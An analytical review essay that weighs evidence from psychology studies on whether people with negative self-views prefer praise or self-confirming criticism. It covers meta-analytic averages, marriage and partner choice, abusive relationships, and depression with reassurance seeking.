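Most experiments on either side involve a few dozen students, so Kwang and Swann combined them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They searched databases and the reference lists of earlier reviews, and asked other researchers for studies the search had missed. They kept only studies that measured participants' self-views, and dropped those in which the self-view and the feedback were about different things, such as one that measured people's views of their social skill and then tested them on a spatial task.

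For each study they calculated two correlations, where 0 means no effect. One measured the main effect of praise (self-enhancement), and the other the interaction between praise and self-views (self-verification).

| Type of response | Studies | People | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about the feedback | 38 | 3,974 | .18 | .30 |
| Feelings after it | 25 | 4,112 | .29 | .13 |
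| Behaviour towards the evaluator | 1 | 24 | .00 | .47 |
| Seeking feedback | 19 | 1,624 | .22 | .25 |

"Thoughts" includes how accurate people found the feedback and whether they took credit or blame for a result. "Feelings" includes mood, satisfaction and liking for the evaluator.

An interaction of .30 doesn't by itself show that people with negative self-views prefer criticism. In a study with equal numbers of people with positive and negative self-views, those with negative self-views lean towards criticism if the self-verification figure is the larger of the two, and towards praise if it is the smaller. So on average they found criticism somewhat more believable than praise, felt better after praise, and were about evenly split over which to seek out.

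We can conclude very little from the behaviour row, because it rests on the 24 people in Swann and Hill's 1982 experiment. Kwang and Swann left out four studies of how long people persist at a task after feedback. Someone might keep going because she enjoyed the feedback or because she wants to prove it wrong.

### How far to trust the averages

Swann is assessing his own theory here, so the choice he and Kwang made about which studies to exclude could have biased these averages. The exclusions did not consistently favor his theory. They raised the self-verification figure for thoughts from .25 to .30, but they also raised the self-enhancement figures for feelings and for feedback seeking by .03 each.

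The exclusions matter most for how accurate people find feedback. Kwang and Swann write that self-enhancement was the stronger effect on perceived accuracy, but their final averages are .31 for self-enhancement and .33 for self-verification. Their reported test covers 1,832 people, the number in all the accuracy studies before the exclusions, when the averages were .27 and .20. Which effect is stronger therefore depends on which studies should be included.

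One of the excluded studies, by Moreland and Sweeney, looked at students' reactions to a midterm exam. Those with low self-esteem generally thought good results described them better than bad ones. Swann and three colleagues had already objected in 1987 that Moreland and Sweeney split their sample in half by self-esteem, and since most students think fairly well of themselves, many in the lower half probably did too. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to much of the research on Swann's side.

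Kwang and Swann's significance tests make the differences look more certain than they are. The tests treat every participant as a separate measurement of the gap between the two effects, although each study provides only one. If we count studies instead, the gaps for thoughts and for feelings are each about three times their standard error. The standard error is roughly how far chance differences between studies would typically move a gap, and researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors. The gap for feedback seeking is about half its standard error, so it is best treated as a tie, though Kwang and Swann count it in favor of self-verification.

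Six of the 19 feedback-seeking studies have a self-enhancement effect of exactly .00, and eight of the 25 studies of feelings have a self-verification effect of .00. Real data hardly ever produce exact zeros, so Kwang and Swann probably entered zero when the original researchers reported only that an effect was not significant. If so, the averages may understate self-enhancement in feedback seeking and self-verification in feelings.

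### Believing criticism and feeling worse after it

The split between thoughts and feelings also appears within a single experiment. In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) recruited students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a questionnaire about social confidence. Each student read aloud passages from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. The experimenter then brought in a handwritten note, prepared in advance, that described the student as either socially confident or anxious around strangers. The students rated how accurate the note was and filled in a mood checklist. In the table, higher numbers mean that students rated the note as more accurate or reported a better mood.

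| | After praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (5 to 45), positive self-views | 32.5 | 10.5 |
| Accuracy (5 to 45), negative self-views | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| Mood (0 to 89), positive self-views | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Mood (0 to 89), negative self-views | 59.9 | 52.0 |

Students with negative self-views believed the criticism more than the praise, but the criticism still put them in a worse mood. They also liked the admirer more than the critic, though by a smaller margin than the other students did. They may have had some reason to believe the criticism, because observers who watched the speeches rated them as less sociable and confident than the other students.

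Swann and colleagues explain this by suggesting that thinking and feeling are partly separate systems, and that feeling is quicker. This resembles Swann's later account of why people in a hurry choose praise.

Ratings of accuracy and mood were only weakly related, which supports the idea of separate systems. Swann and colleagues found that the mood gap between praise and criticism shrank from about 15 points to 5 when students rated the feedback's accuracy before their mood. They take this as a sign that thinking gradually overrides feeling. But the gap also shrank for students with positive self-views, who had no conflict between belief and feeling. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that the mood may simply have worn off.

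Supporters of self-enhancement could argue that feelings are the best guide to what people really want. Kwang and Swann reply that they see no reason to trust feelings more than choices or beliefs. They also suspect that people enjoy praise because it tends to bring other good things, such as a pay rise or a new friend. This second reply doesn't help their case much, because people who like praise for what it brings still like it.

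### Blood pressure, faces and collages

People may also be bad at reporting their feelings. Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013), in *Consistency Over Flattery*, suspected that participants say praise pleased them partly because success is supposed to make people happy. They put 151 students at Berkeley and Harvard through a mock job interview. Partway through each student's speech, two interviewers either smiled, nodded and praised it, or frowned, shook their heads and criticised it.

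On the questionnaires, students reported feeling worse after criticism whatever their self-esteem, as in 1987. But among students who received criticism, blood pressure during the questions that followed rose more in those with higher self-esteem. In students with lower self-esteem, it rose slightly more after praise than after criticism, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Ashokkumar and Swann say that praise threatens people with negative self-views and criticism rouses them to approach. That goes further than the data, because a rise in blood pressure doesn't show whether a person feels threatened or roused to approach.

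Coders also watched silent videos of the Berkeley students. Those with high self-esteem looked much happier after praise than after criticism, while those with low self-esteem looked about equally happy after either. At Harvard the students made collages, and six professional artists rated how creative they were. Students with low self-esteem did clearly better after criticism than after praise. Ayduk and colleagues suggest that people use up effort resisting feedback that doesn't fit their self-view and have less left for the next task. Only 68 students made collages, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

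"Low self-esteem" again meant low for a student. Ayduk and colleagues estimated these results for someone one standard deviation below average, which is about 4.3 at Berkeley and 3.9 at Harvard on a scale from 1 to 6, both above the midpoint of 3.5. The bodily measures therefore show that criticism is less stressful for people who think somewhat less of themselves, but not that they enjoy it. Ayduk and colleagues also concede that people with low self-esteem may get less pleasure from praise because they don't believe it, which is close to Gregg's explanation.

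### Being sure of a self-view and caring about it

Whether people prefer confirmation to praise may depend on how sure they are of their self-view. In 1984 Swann and Ely gave interviewers a false idea of the person they were about to question, for example that an extravert was an introvert. Interviewees who were sure of their self-views kept behaving in line with them. Those who were unsure tended to act as the interviewer expected, but only when the interviewer was confident in that expectation. Being an introvert isn't clearly good or bad, so a wish for praise can't easily explain this result. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show what people do when confirmation is unpleasant.

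Pelham distinguished certainty from importance in a 1991 paper on self-knowledge. A woman may be quite sure that she can't sing and not care at all. Swann and Pelham studied both in *Who Wants Out When the Going Gets Good?* (2002), a field study of college roommates. Only students who were certain of their self-views, or who considered them important, preferred roommates who confirmed them. For the whole sample of 227, Kwang and Swann put the effects at .14 for self-enhancement and .13 for self-verification, so the average over everyone doesn't show that confirmation mattered only to some students.

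Swann's theory predicts both findings. Markant's model of how people judge an evaluator's reliability also predicts the effect of certainty, but it explains the effect of importance less easily, since caring about a trait doesn't make an evaluator better informed. People may be surer of the traits they care about, though, in which case the model could explain both.

Swann and colleagues measured certainty in their 1987 experiment and found that it had no effect on students' thoughts about the feedback or on their moods. This may be because students from the top and bottom fifths were already fairly sure of their self-views, or because certainty matters more when people choose whom to live with than when they judge a stranger's note.

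### The risk of rejection

In most of these experiments, choosing the critic is safe because the critic is still willing to spend time with the participant. Rudich and Vallacher (1999), in *To belong or to self-enhance?*, separated what evaluators thought of a participant from whether they wanted a relationship with that participant. Across four studies, people with high self-esteem chose the evaluator who thought well of them, whether or not that person wanted a relationship, while people with low self-esteem chose the evaluator who wanted one, whatever that person thought of them.

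So a person with low self-esteem may choose a critic because he seems willing to accept her, faults included. She has little use for compliments from someone who seems uninterested in her, and no reason to choose a critic who seems likely to reject her.

In Rudich and Vallacher's second study the critic did seem likely to reject the participant, and the usual pattern reversed. Kwang and Swann calculate a self-enhancement effect of .60 and a self-verification effect of −.62, meaning that people with low self-esteem favoured praise even more than people with high self-esteem did. They excluded the study from their final analysis because a critic who leaves can't go on confirming anything. That is a sensible reading of the theory, but the result for feedback seeking is fragile. Adding this one study of 50 people back would change the averages from .22 for self-enhancement and .25 for self-verification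 to .23 and .22, so self-verification would no longer be the larger effect.

In *Self-esteem moderates preferences for accepting versus rejecting interaction partners*, Rudich, Sedikides and Gregg (2006) found that people with high self-esteem were more willing than people with low self-esteem to meet an evaluator who rejected them. In their second experiment, all the evaluators gave unfavourable feedback, but they differed in social status. Only people with high self-esteem chose a high-status evaluator who rejected them over a low-status one who accepted them. Because all the feedback was unfavourable, neither a preference for praise nor a preference for confirmation explains the difference. People with low self-esteem seem to have cared more about being accepted than about the evaluator's status.

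Kwang and Swann conclude that people want to belong as well as to be admired and to have their self-views confirmed, and that they stop seeking confirmation when seeking it might end the relationship. They use this risk to explain why dating and married couples differ. But people can lose a relationship by disappointing an admirer as well as by displeasing a critic. Fear of rejection can therefore explain a preference for either evaluator, unless researchers ask participants beforehand how likely each one is to reject them.

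### Praise that sets a standard

Adults often try to help children with low self-esteem by praising them more lavishly. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues asked 712 Dutch adults what they would say to imaginary children who had done well at something. The adults used inflated praise, with words such as "incredibly" or "perfect", in 33% of their replies to children with low self-esteem and 18% of their replies to children with high self-esteem. The researchers then filmed 114 parents at home giving their children maths exercises for about five minutes. The parents praised their children about six times on average, and a quarter of the praise was inflated. Children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise, even after the researchers accounted for the number of correct answers.

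In the third study, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied a van Gogh painting at a science museum, and each received a note from a supposed professional painter. The note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful" or "beautiful", or didn't comment on it. The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of figures, each with an easy one and a hard one. The experimenter told them they might make many mistakes on the hard figures but would learn a lot.

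Children with lower self-esteem chose fewer hard figures than children with higher self-esteem after the inflated praise, but more after the plain praise. When the painter said nothing about the drawing, self-esteem made no difference. So modest praise seems to have encouraged the children with lower self-esteem, and they did not reject praise in general.

If inflated praise discouraged the children because it clashed with their self-views, those with low self-esteem should have doubted it, but they rated the inflated note just as sincere as the plain one. Brummelman and colleagues think the word "incredibly" set a standard that these children feared they couldn't meet again. That fits the idea that people avoid admirers for fear of disappointing them. The sincerity ratings don't fully answer Swann, because a child can believe that a painter means his praise and still think he is wrong. The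 researchers also measured the children's general self-worth, not what they thought of their drawing.

The effect was small. Inflated praise reliably did worse than plain praise only for children more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average, or about one child in ten if the scores followed a bell curve.

### Praise from oneself

Wood, Perunovic and Lee reported in *Positive self-statements* (2009) that telling themselves they are lovable could make people with low self-esteem feel worse. In two experiments, these people felt worse if they repeated "I'm a lovable person" than if they did not, and worse if they concentrated on how the statement was true than if they considered how it was both true and not true. Since the praise came from themselves, they had no admirer to disappoint. The result fits both Swann's theory and Gregg's, since the statement contradicts what these people believe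 and is hard for them to accept.

Later researchers have not found the same harm. Flynn and Bordieri (2020), in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, assigned about 225 people either to repeat positive statements or to a group without them. The two groups did not differ in mood or momentary self-esteem, regardless of participants' usual level of self-esteem, so the study found neither the harm to people with low self-esteem nor the benefit to people with high self-esteem. In a second study of 237 people, they compared positive statements with writing about one's values and again found no difference. This comparison is less informative about the 2009 result, because both groups did something that might have helped.

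*Do positive affirmations work?*, an article from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, describes a 2025 study of adults with symptoms of depression but no diagnosis. Those who wrote personal positive statements twice a day reported better self-esteem after 15 days than those who didn't. People who write their own statements, rather than repeating one a researcher gives them, may choose things they already half believe.

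Wood had suggested something similar. According to National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking*, she thought people might do better with specific statements that are hard to dispute, such as "I choose good gifts for people" instead of "I'm a generous person". A person who thinks badly of herself in general can accept that she chooses good gifts without deciding that she is generous. This is plausible, especially since people with low self-esteem usually credit themselves with some good attributes. But if the original harm is in doubt, researchers would need to show that specific statements help, not just that they avoid the harm.

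### Taking in a compliment

In *More Than Words* (2007), Marigold, Holmes and Ross tried to change how people interpret a compliment they have already received. They asked people in romantic relationships to recall a compliment from their partner. Some participants then described the event in concrete detail, while others explained why their partner admired them and what the compliment meant to them and for the relationship.

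When people with low self-esteem were prompted to explain what a partner's compliment meant, they felt about as good about the compliment, themselves and the relationship as people with high self-esteem did. The effect was still there two weeks later. Without the prompt, they tended to get much less from their partners' compliments.

The instruction probably worked because it presented the partner's admiration as real. Participants had to explain the admiration instead of deciding whether to believe it, so they had less opportunity to argue with it. The compliment also came from someone who knew them and had chosen to be with them, so it was less likely than a laboratory stranger's praise to be uninformed or soon followed by rejection. The experiment supports the view that people with low self-esteem can enjoy praise once they accept it. But the participants already had partners, so it doesn't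 show whether they would choose an admiring partner over a critical one.

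## Partner choice and marriage among people with negative self-views

Married people have had years to learn what their spouses think of them, and they have more at stake than a student choosing whom to chat with for 15 minutes. If people with negative self-views want others to confirm those views, that preference should affect whom they stay with.

### Commitment to a critical spouse

Swann, Hixon and De La Ronde (1992), in *Embracing the Bitter “Truth”*, found that married people with positive self-views were more committed to spouses who thought well of them, while those with negative self-views were more committed to spouses who thought poorly of them. Most of the experiments did not produce this full reversal.

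The researchers say that people with negative self-views embrace partners who "derogate" them, but that word suggests contempt, and their questionnaire measured something milder. People used it to compare themselves and their partners with others on ten attributes, such as looks, musical ability and athletic ability. A husband who "thinks poorly" of his wife by this measure may only have ranked her low at sport and music, perhaps accurately.

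In 1994 the same three researchers compared married and dating couples and found the preference for confirmation only in the married ones. Kwang and Swann later calculated how strongly a partner's opinion was related to how intimate people felt with that partner. For the 179 dating people, the effect was .19 for having a partner who thought highly of them and .00 for having a partner who saw them as they saw themselves. For the 165 married people, the effects were .00 and .30, respectively.

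Kwang and Swann attribute the difference to the risk of rejection. A boyfriend who thinks you are dull may be about to leave, so his opinion is bad news even if you agree with it, whereas a husband has already committed. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that people stop wanting only praise once they feel sure the partner is "hooked".

Swann had earlier offered a different explanation, that people mind being misjudged only by someone who ought to know them. He supports it with a study of 7,758 college students. During their first two years in a job, self-esteem did not change how pay affected whether they stayed. After that, people with low self-esteem tended to stay if their pay was flat and leave if it was rising, while people with high self-esteem were more likely to stay if it was rising. Swann thinks those with low self-esteem felt that, after two years, their employer should have known them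 too well to pay them so much. But higher pay often brings more responsibility, and people who doubt themselves may have left to escape it.

The two explanations make different predictions about couples who have dated for years without committing. If people want flattery because they fear rejection, these couples should still want it, but if familiarity matters, they should want confirmation. A 2006 study by Campbell, Lackenbauer and Muise found that couples wanted confirmation more the longer they had been together. Couples tend to become both more familiar and more committed over time, though, so this result fits either explanation.

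Room-mates get to know each other well, and losing one matters little, so both explanations predict that they will want their self-views confirmed. In Swann and Pelham's study, *Who Wants Out When the Going Gets Good?*, students with firmly held self-views made plans to find another room-mate if their current one saw them either more or less favourably than they saw themselves. Some may not have moved, since planning to move is easier than moving.

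### Happier with a partner who idealises you

Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996), in *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 98 dating couples and 82 couples they treated as married, though 11 of the latter were engaged and 11 were living together. Everyone rated themselves and their partner from 1 to 9 on 21 qualities, such as kindness, patience, moodiness, laziness and wit, and answered three questions about their happiness in the relationship. In both samples, people were happier if their partner rated them more favourably than their self-ratings would predict.

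They also tested directly whether people were happier when their partner's view of them matched their own. In the married sample, a match had almost no effect (.05 for men and −.02 for women). When they divided people into three groups by self-esteem, even those in the lowest group tended to be happier if their partner thought highly of them. Among dating women, a match seemed to reduce happiness, but this result disappeared when the researchers left out one extremely unhappy woman.

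However, hardly anyone in the study had a negative self-view. The married participants' average self-rating was about 6.2, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about one in 20 of the 150 people in the analysis rated themselves below the midpoint of 5. So the study shows that people who think fairly well of themselves like their partners to think even better of them, but it provides little evidence about people who think they are worthless.

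Kwang and Swann have a different objection to a later study by the same team, which found no preference for confirmation among participants counted as married. Many of them were living together unmarried. Without these couples, married men showed a preference for confirmation that just missed statistical significance. This objection is weaker against the 1996 results, which Murray and colleagues report were the same when they analysed only the married couples.

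### What the researchers measured

Part of the disagreement may come from the qualities the researchers chose. Murray and colleagues suggest that people want accuracy about public matters, such as athletic ability, and flattery about vaguer ones, such as warmth. A woman who fell over in every gym class won't enjoy being called athletic, but if she worries that shyness makes her seem cold, she may be glad to be called warm. They checked this by looking separately at the most public qualities on their list, such as intelligence and wit, and still found no preference for confirmation. They also gave Swann's questionnaire to 56 of the dating participants, who were again happier with partners who idealised them. But Swann also found that dating people prefer flattery, so this result doesn't separate the two views.

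Kwang and Swann make a similar distinction for a different reason. They argue that a spouse who agrees that you are cold and thoughtless has a reason to leave you, but a spouse who agrees that you can't sing does not.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Murray and colleagues asked how happy people were, while Swann's group asked about commitment and intimacy. In experiments, praise tends to put people in a better mood even when they don't believe it. A woman might therefore enjoy her husband's exaggerated opinion of her and still feel that he doesn't quite know her.

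A spouse's opinion can also be both flattering and accurate. Suppose a woman gives herself 7 out of 10 for intellect, 5 for social skill and 2 for sport, and her husband gives her 9, 7 and 4. He rates her two points higher on everything but ranks her strengths and weaknesses in the same order. A researcher who compares the averages will conclude that he idealises her, while one who correlates the two sets of ratings will find perfect agreement. Lackenbauer et al. therefore think that people want partners to see them both charitably and accurately.

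Murray's married couples partly agreed with each other's self-views and modestly idealized each other. People's self-ratings correlated with their spouses' ratings of them at about .4 on average, and people rated their spouses 6.51 on average, while the spouses rated themselves 6.24.

The best evidence on whether the choice of measure matters comes from two samples of married couples that Neff and Karney reported in 2005, because the couples and the outcome were the same for both measures. By Kwang and Swann's calculations, having a spouse who confirmed a person's overall view of their own worth made almost no difference to whether the couple divorced (.03 in one sample and −.06 in the other). Having a spouse who confirmed specific self-views made divorce somewhat less likely (.14 and .17). The samples had only 82 and 169 people, so the .14 could easily be chance, and the .17 only just passes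 the usual test for statistical significance.

Burke and Harrod (2005), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, followed newlyweds for three years to test whether a spouse's overly high opinion causes trouble as well as an overly low one. Self-enhancement theory predicts trouble only from the low opinion, but overall the results favoured theories that predict trouble from both. Ashokkumar and Swann add that people whose spouses did not confirm their negative self-views were especially likely to divorce. The effects were small, however. Kwang and Swann put the effect of confirmation at .12 for separation or divorce and .06 for negative feelings.

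*'Idealizing' Your Spouse Makes an Ideal Marriage* (McMillen, 2011) describes, for a general audience, a study of 193 newlywed couples. People who idealised their spouses when they married were more likely to be happy three years later. This doesn't necessarily contradict Swann's theory, although it seems to, because the theory is about the person being idealised, and a husband's happiness doesn't show how his wife feels about his admiration.

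### Sorting the studies by risk of rejection

Kwang and Swann split the studies of couples into two groups, based on their own estimate of how likely a partner's low opinion was to lead to rejection, and pooled each group separately.

| Risk of rejection | Studies | People | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 1,529 | .31 | .08 |
| Low | 5 | 862 | .05 | .19 |

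Kwang and Swann inferred the risk of rejection from the type of study rather than measuring it. They counted every dating study as high-risk, along with marriage studies that asked about warmth and similar qualities or about overall worth, and counted the rest as low-risk. This follows from their theory, but it puts Murray's married couples and Swann's in different groups. Averaged across all eight married samples regardless of group, counting Neff and Karney's couples once, self-enhancement is about .17 and self-verification about .08. So the pooled studies show a preference for confirmation in marriage only if we accept grouping some marriages with dating relationships.

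The groups also differ in what the researchers measured. All the studies of satisfaction are in the high-risk group, while the low-risk group contains only studies of intimacy, separation and divorce. Kwang and Swann acknowledge that they can't say much about marital satisfaction when the risk is low.

Kwang and Swann excluded two studies from the low-risk group. Before that, the averages were nearly equal, at .15 and .17. One of the excluded studies had asked people what they thought their spouses thought of them, and Kwang and Swann dropped it because people may assume that others share their opinion of themselves. That is a real problem, but a woman's impression of her husband's opinion matters as well, because his low opinion can hardly reassure her if she doesn't know about it.

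The high-risk group's average of .08 is positive only because of a study of initial romantic attraction by Katz and Beach. Its self-verification figure is .88, while the other nine range from −.19 to .20 and average −.04. The risk of rejection should be greatest when two people have only just met, so either the .88 is a fluke or fear of rejection doesn't always suppress the wish for confirmation.

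### How partners come to agree

Except for the study of initial attraction, this research concerns people who already have partners. If a woman with a low opinion of herself has a husband who also thinks poorly of her, she may have chosen him for that reason, but they could have come to agree in other ways.

If a woman with a negative self-view has a husband who shares it, she may have persuaded him, or he may have persuaded her. *Identity Negotiation in Roommate Relationships* (McNulty and Swann, 1994) followed 69 pairs of new room-mates in one study and 95 in another. Students' self-views predicted how their room-mates' opinions of them changed, and the room-mates' first opinions predicted how the students' self-views changed. Both effects occurred with negative as well as positive opinions, though few pairs showed both effects. According to Swann, students changed their room-mates' opinions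 of them more than the room-mates changed the students' self-views.

Intimacy could also lead spouses to agree about each other's flaws. Close couples tell each other more, including what they dislike about themselves, so a husband who knows his wife well will learn that she thinks she is bad at sport and may come to agree. In that case, the 1992 result would show that close couples know each other's weaknesses, not that people want their spouses to think poorly of them. Murray and her colleagues acknowledge that their results have the same problem, since happiness may lead people to idealise their partners. Studies that predict later divorce, such as Burke and Harrod's, are better evidence, but couples who don't know each other well when they marry may be more likely to divorce for other reasons.

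In a 1985 experiment, Swann and Predmore gave people an evaluation that contradicted their self-views and had them read it beside either their partner or a stranger. People changed their self-views less if they were with a partner who already saw them as they saw themselves than if they were with a stranger or a partner who didn't. This was as true of negative self-views as of positive ones. So a partner who shares your low opinion of yourself may help to preserve it, whatever your reasons for choosing them.

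In *How negative self-views may interfere with building positive relationships*, van Schie, Whiting and Grenyer (2024) interviewed 43 students with moderate to high levels of the features of borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves an unstable and very negative sense of self. The students believed that three experts would listen to a recording of their interview and choose words to describe them, but everyone received the same 45 words, such as "kind", "practical" and "boring". One expert was mostly complimentary, one mostly critical and one in between. At four points, the students rated how much they liked and trusted each expert and how close they felt to them.

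Students with more negative self-views felt less drawn to the complimentary expert than other students did, as Swann predicts, and praise lowered their mood. Swann also predicts that they would feel more drawn to the critic, but they did not. With 43 participants, the study could have missed a modest attraction to the critic, and reactions to a panel the students never met are weak evidence about how people choose a spouse. Still, the results suggest that people with negative self-views may end up with critical partners because they avoid people who admire them.

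Some of that distance may come from how they interpret compliments. Ashokkumar and Swann describe a 2017 study by Kille and colleagues in which people with negative self-views devalued their partners' compliments because these didn't fit how they saw themselves. When they thought of a compliment concretely, as a remark about one thing they had done, they enjoyed it as much as people with high self-esteem did. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Marigold and colleagues, in which explaining what a compliment meant helped. Ashokkumar and Swann reconcile the two by pointing out that Marigold's instructions presented the partner's admiration as a fact, whereas people who think about the general meaning of a compliment are more likely to compare it with their self-view and reject it.

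### Staying with an abusive partner

People sometimes use self-verification to explain why people stay with abusive partners, and Swann's own writing encourages this. Ashokkumar and Swann say the motive may lead people with negative self-views to tolerate poor treatment, including from "disparaging marriage partners". For the marriage claim they cite an experiment by Swann and Predmore, which showed that partners who agree with each other's self-views help protect those views, but did not test whether anyone tolerates mistreatment.

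Swann had earlier quoted a therapist's account of a patient, Ms W, who saw past abuse as a fair reflection of her worth. She became more depressed the better her new partner treated her, and kept looking for proof that he was unfaithful, though he wasn't. This is an example of someone unsettled by kindness, but it is a single case, and her partner was caring.

He also cites a 1995 conference paper he wrote with Buckner, in which women with low self-esteem seemed especially likely to be married to hostile, arrogant and domineering men. Women with such husbands were especially likely to report physical abuse. The low self-esteem could be a result of the marriage, because living with a man who insults you is likely to lower your self-esteem. To test whether low self-esteem leads women to choose such men, researchers would have to measure it before the women met their partners.

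Even if the theory is right about partner choice, it does not imply that anyone wants abuse. Swann argues that a person with a negative self-view picks a partner who shares that view, and that such a partner is more likely to reject her altogether and, in some cases, to abuse her. On this account, she wanted him to know her faults, and abuse was a risk of choosing him. Kwang and Swann likewise write that low self-esteem doesn't mean a person "expects or desires to be physically abused".

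Kwang and Swann left one study of 82 women in dating relationships out of their final averages. In it, Katz, Arias and Beach compared the women's self-esteem with their partners' psychological and physical abuse. Kwang and Swann's figures for the study are .37 for self-enhancement and .11 for self-verification, and with so few women the .11 could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the figures mean that women with low self-esteem, like the other women, had closer and more stable relationships when their partners abused them less. Swann expects the wish for confirmation to show mainly in marriage, so a study of dating relationships doesn't settle what happens there. But it gives no support to the idea that abuse suits people who think badly of themselves. People also stay with violent partners because they fear what will happen if they leave, or because they have children or no money of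 their own, and these reasons apply whatever they think of themselves.

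## Depression, the search for criticism and the reactions of others

Depressed people tend to think badly of themselves, and during an episode they can be very sure of this view. If Swann's theory is correct, they should be among the people most likely to prefer criticism. They also tend to put off the people around them, and psychologists disagree about why. They may want criticism, or they may want comfort but ask for it in a way that drives people away.

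### Asking for comfort and doubting it

In 1976 the American psychologist James Coyne proposed what became known as the interpersonal theory of depression. He thought that depressed people may be right that they get little support, because they behave in ways that make others less supportive. Clinicians had mostly assumed that depressed people receive support and fail to see it.

Suppose a depressed woman feels guilty and worthless and asks her husband whether he still loves her. He says yes and comforts her. She wonders whether he said it only because she was crying, so she asks again the next day, and he reassures her a little less warmly. After some weeks he is irritated, and he answers curtly or finds reasons to stay late at work. She concludes that he never really loved her. She now has some evidence for her original doubt, and she feels worse, which gives her more reason to ask.

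Psychologists call her behaviour excessive reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly asking whether one is loved or worthy, even after being told so. *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* (Kristensen, Urke et al., 2022) describes it as an attempt to relieve guilt and feelings of low worth. The sequence depends on the husband losing patience, so it might not unfold the same way with a chatbot.

In Coyne's account, she wants to hear that her husband loves her. Giesler and colleagues call this the "ironic perspective" because the wish for a good opinion ends up producing a bad one. But it leaves unexplained why she doesn't accept the reassurance she wants so much.

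The American psychologist Thomas Joiner and his colleagues found an answer in Swann's work. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Joiner, Alfano and Metalsky, 1993) combined Coyne's theory with the 1987 experiment in which students with negative self-views believed criticism but felt worse after it. In the combined theory, the woman enjoys her husband's reassurance at first, then compares it with what she believes about herself and can't accept it. So she asks for criticism, which she can believe. The criticism hurts, which gives her a reason to want comfort again.

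This gives her husband a second reason to be annoyed, because she asks him on Monday whether he loves her and on Tuesday what he finds most tiresome about her. Jennissen, Sandmeir and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Dynamics of following and leading* that people find the inconsistency itself irritating, on top of the constant demands.

### Choosing the unfavourable profile

The combined account holds only if depressed people seek criticism as well as comfort. Swann, Wenzlaff, Krull and Pelham tested this in 1992 with students, using a short symptom questionnaire to class some of them as depressed. Depressed students were more likely than others to choose to meet someone who had rated them unfavourably. They were also more likely to ask people, including their room-mates, questions that invite criticism.

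In the last of these studies, the researchers gave students either praise or criticism, recorded their mood, and then let them choose what further feedback to receive. Students with negative self-views were sad and upset after criticism and pleased after praise, much as in 1987, but they then asked for more criticism.

Four years later Giesler and colleagues repeated the test with clinically depressed people, who were the third group in the experiment with the two personality profiles and their short summaries. All 28 had scored high on a depression questionnaire and met the criteria for major depression in a structured clinical interview. Nearly half came from the wider community, and the rest were students. Participants used scales from 1 to 11 to rate how much they wanted to read each profile and how accurate they thought it was.

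| | Chose the unfavourable profile | Wish to read it | Wish to read the favourable one | Accuracy of the unfavourable summary | Accuracy of the favourable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem | 25% | 8.40 | 9.40 | 2.45 | 9.70 |
| Low self-esteem | 64% | 8.64 | 8.24 | 6.48 | 6.60 |
| Depressed | 82% | 9.86 | 7.93 | 7.89 | 5.67 |

The 82% was 23 out of 28 people. A fair coin would give 23 or more heads in 28 throws about once in 2,000 attempts, so this preference is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas the 64% in the low self-esteem group could be. The depressed participants also rated their desire to read the unfavourable profile almost two points higher than their desire to read the favourable one. Very few experiments on self-verification have found this reversal in ratings as well as in choices.

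The depressed group and the low self-esteem group had almost the same self-esteem, with average scores of 18.8 and 20.4 out of 40, so lower self-esteem does not explain the depressed group's preference for criticism. Giesler and colleagues suggest that the unfavourable summary fitted the depressed group better, because it described someone unhappy and unconfident, and depressed people really are unhappy. When the researchers took into account how accurate people found the summary, which group they belonged to no longer affected their preference.

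That explanation supports Gregg's view as much as Swann's, since Gregg thinks people choose criticism because they believe it. The depressed participants may not have seen the unfavourable summary as much of a criticism. They rated its favourability at 6.41 on a scale whose midpoint is 6, while the high self-esteem group gave it 2.95. Giesler and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People rated the summaries after choosing, so those who had picked the unfavourable one may have come to see it as less negative to spare their own feelings. Or depressed people may hear so much criticism that a moderate amount no longer stands out.

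The depressed participants still wanted to hear about their strengths. Before seeing the summaries, participants ranked five of their attributes by how much they wanted to hear about each, as in the 1989 computer experiment. All three groups tended to rank their better attributes higher, but 58% of the high self-esteem group ranked their best attribute first, compared with 48% of the low self-esteem group and 36% of the depressed group. Giesler and colleagues conclude that depressed people pass up even praise they would believe. This may be too strong, because the depressed participants rated their attributes more evenly than the high self-esteem group did. For many of them, the best attribute may not have stood out much.

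### Preference, balance or indifference

The 1992 studies drew two published replies in the same journal. In one, Lauren Alloy and Abigail Lipman asked whether the results showed a preference for criticism or only balance, an equal interest in good and bad news. A balanced person seems negative compared with most people, who lean towards praise.

This could happen with one of the standard measures, the Feedback Seeking Questionnaire, which Swann's group designed for the 1992 studies and which Valentiner, Hiraoka and Skowronski (2014) describe in *Borderline Personality Disorder Features, Self-Verification, and Committed Relationships*. People imagine that someone close to them will answer questions about them. In each area, such as friendship, they pick two of six questions, three of which are about faults, as the women in the 1989 experiment did. If cheerful people usually pick two questions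 about strengths, and depressed people pick one about a strength and one about a fault, depression will correlate with "negative feedback seeking" even if no depressed person asks about more faults than strengths.

Valentiner and colleagues argue that when people with lower self-esteem pick more negative questions, this suggests self-verification, because the usual alternative explanation, a wish for self-improvement, tends to be stronger in people with higher self-esteem. Their argument addresses self-improvement but not balance. The correlations are also small, at −.21 for general self-esteem in an earlier study by Valentiner's group and −.13 for social confidence in their own sample of 329 students.

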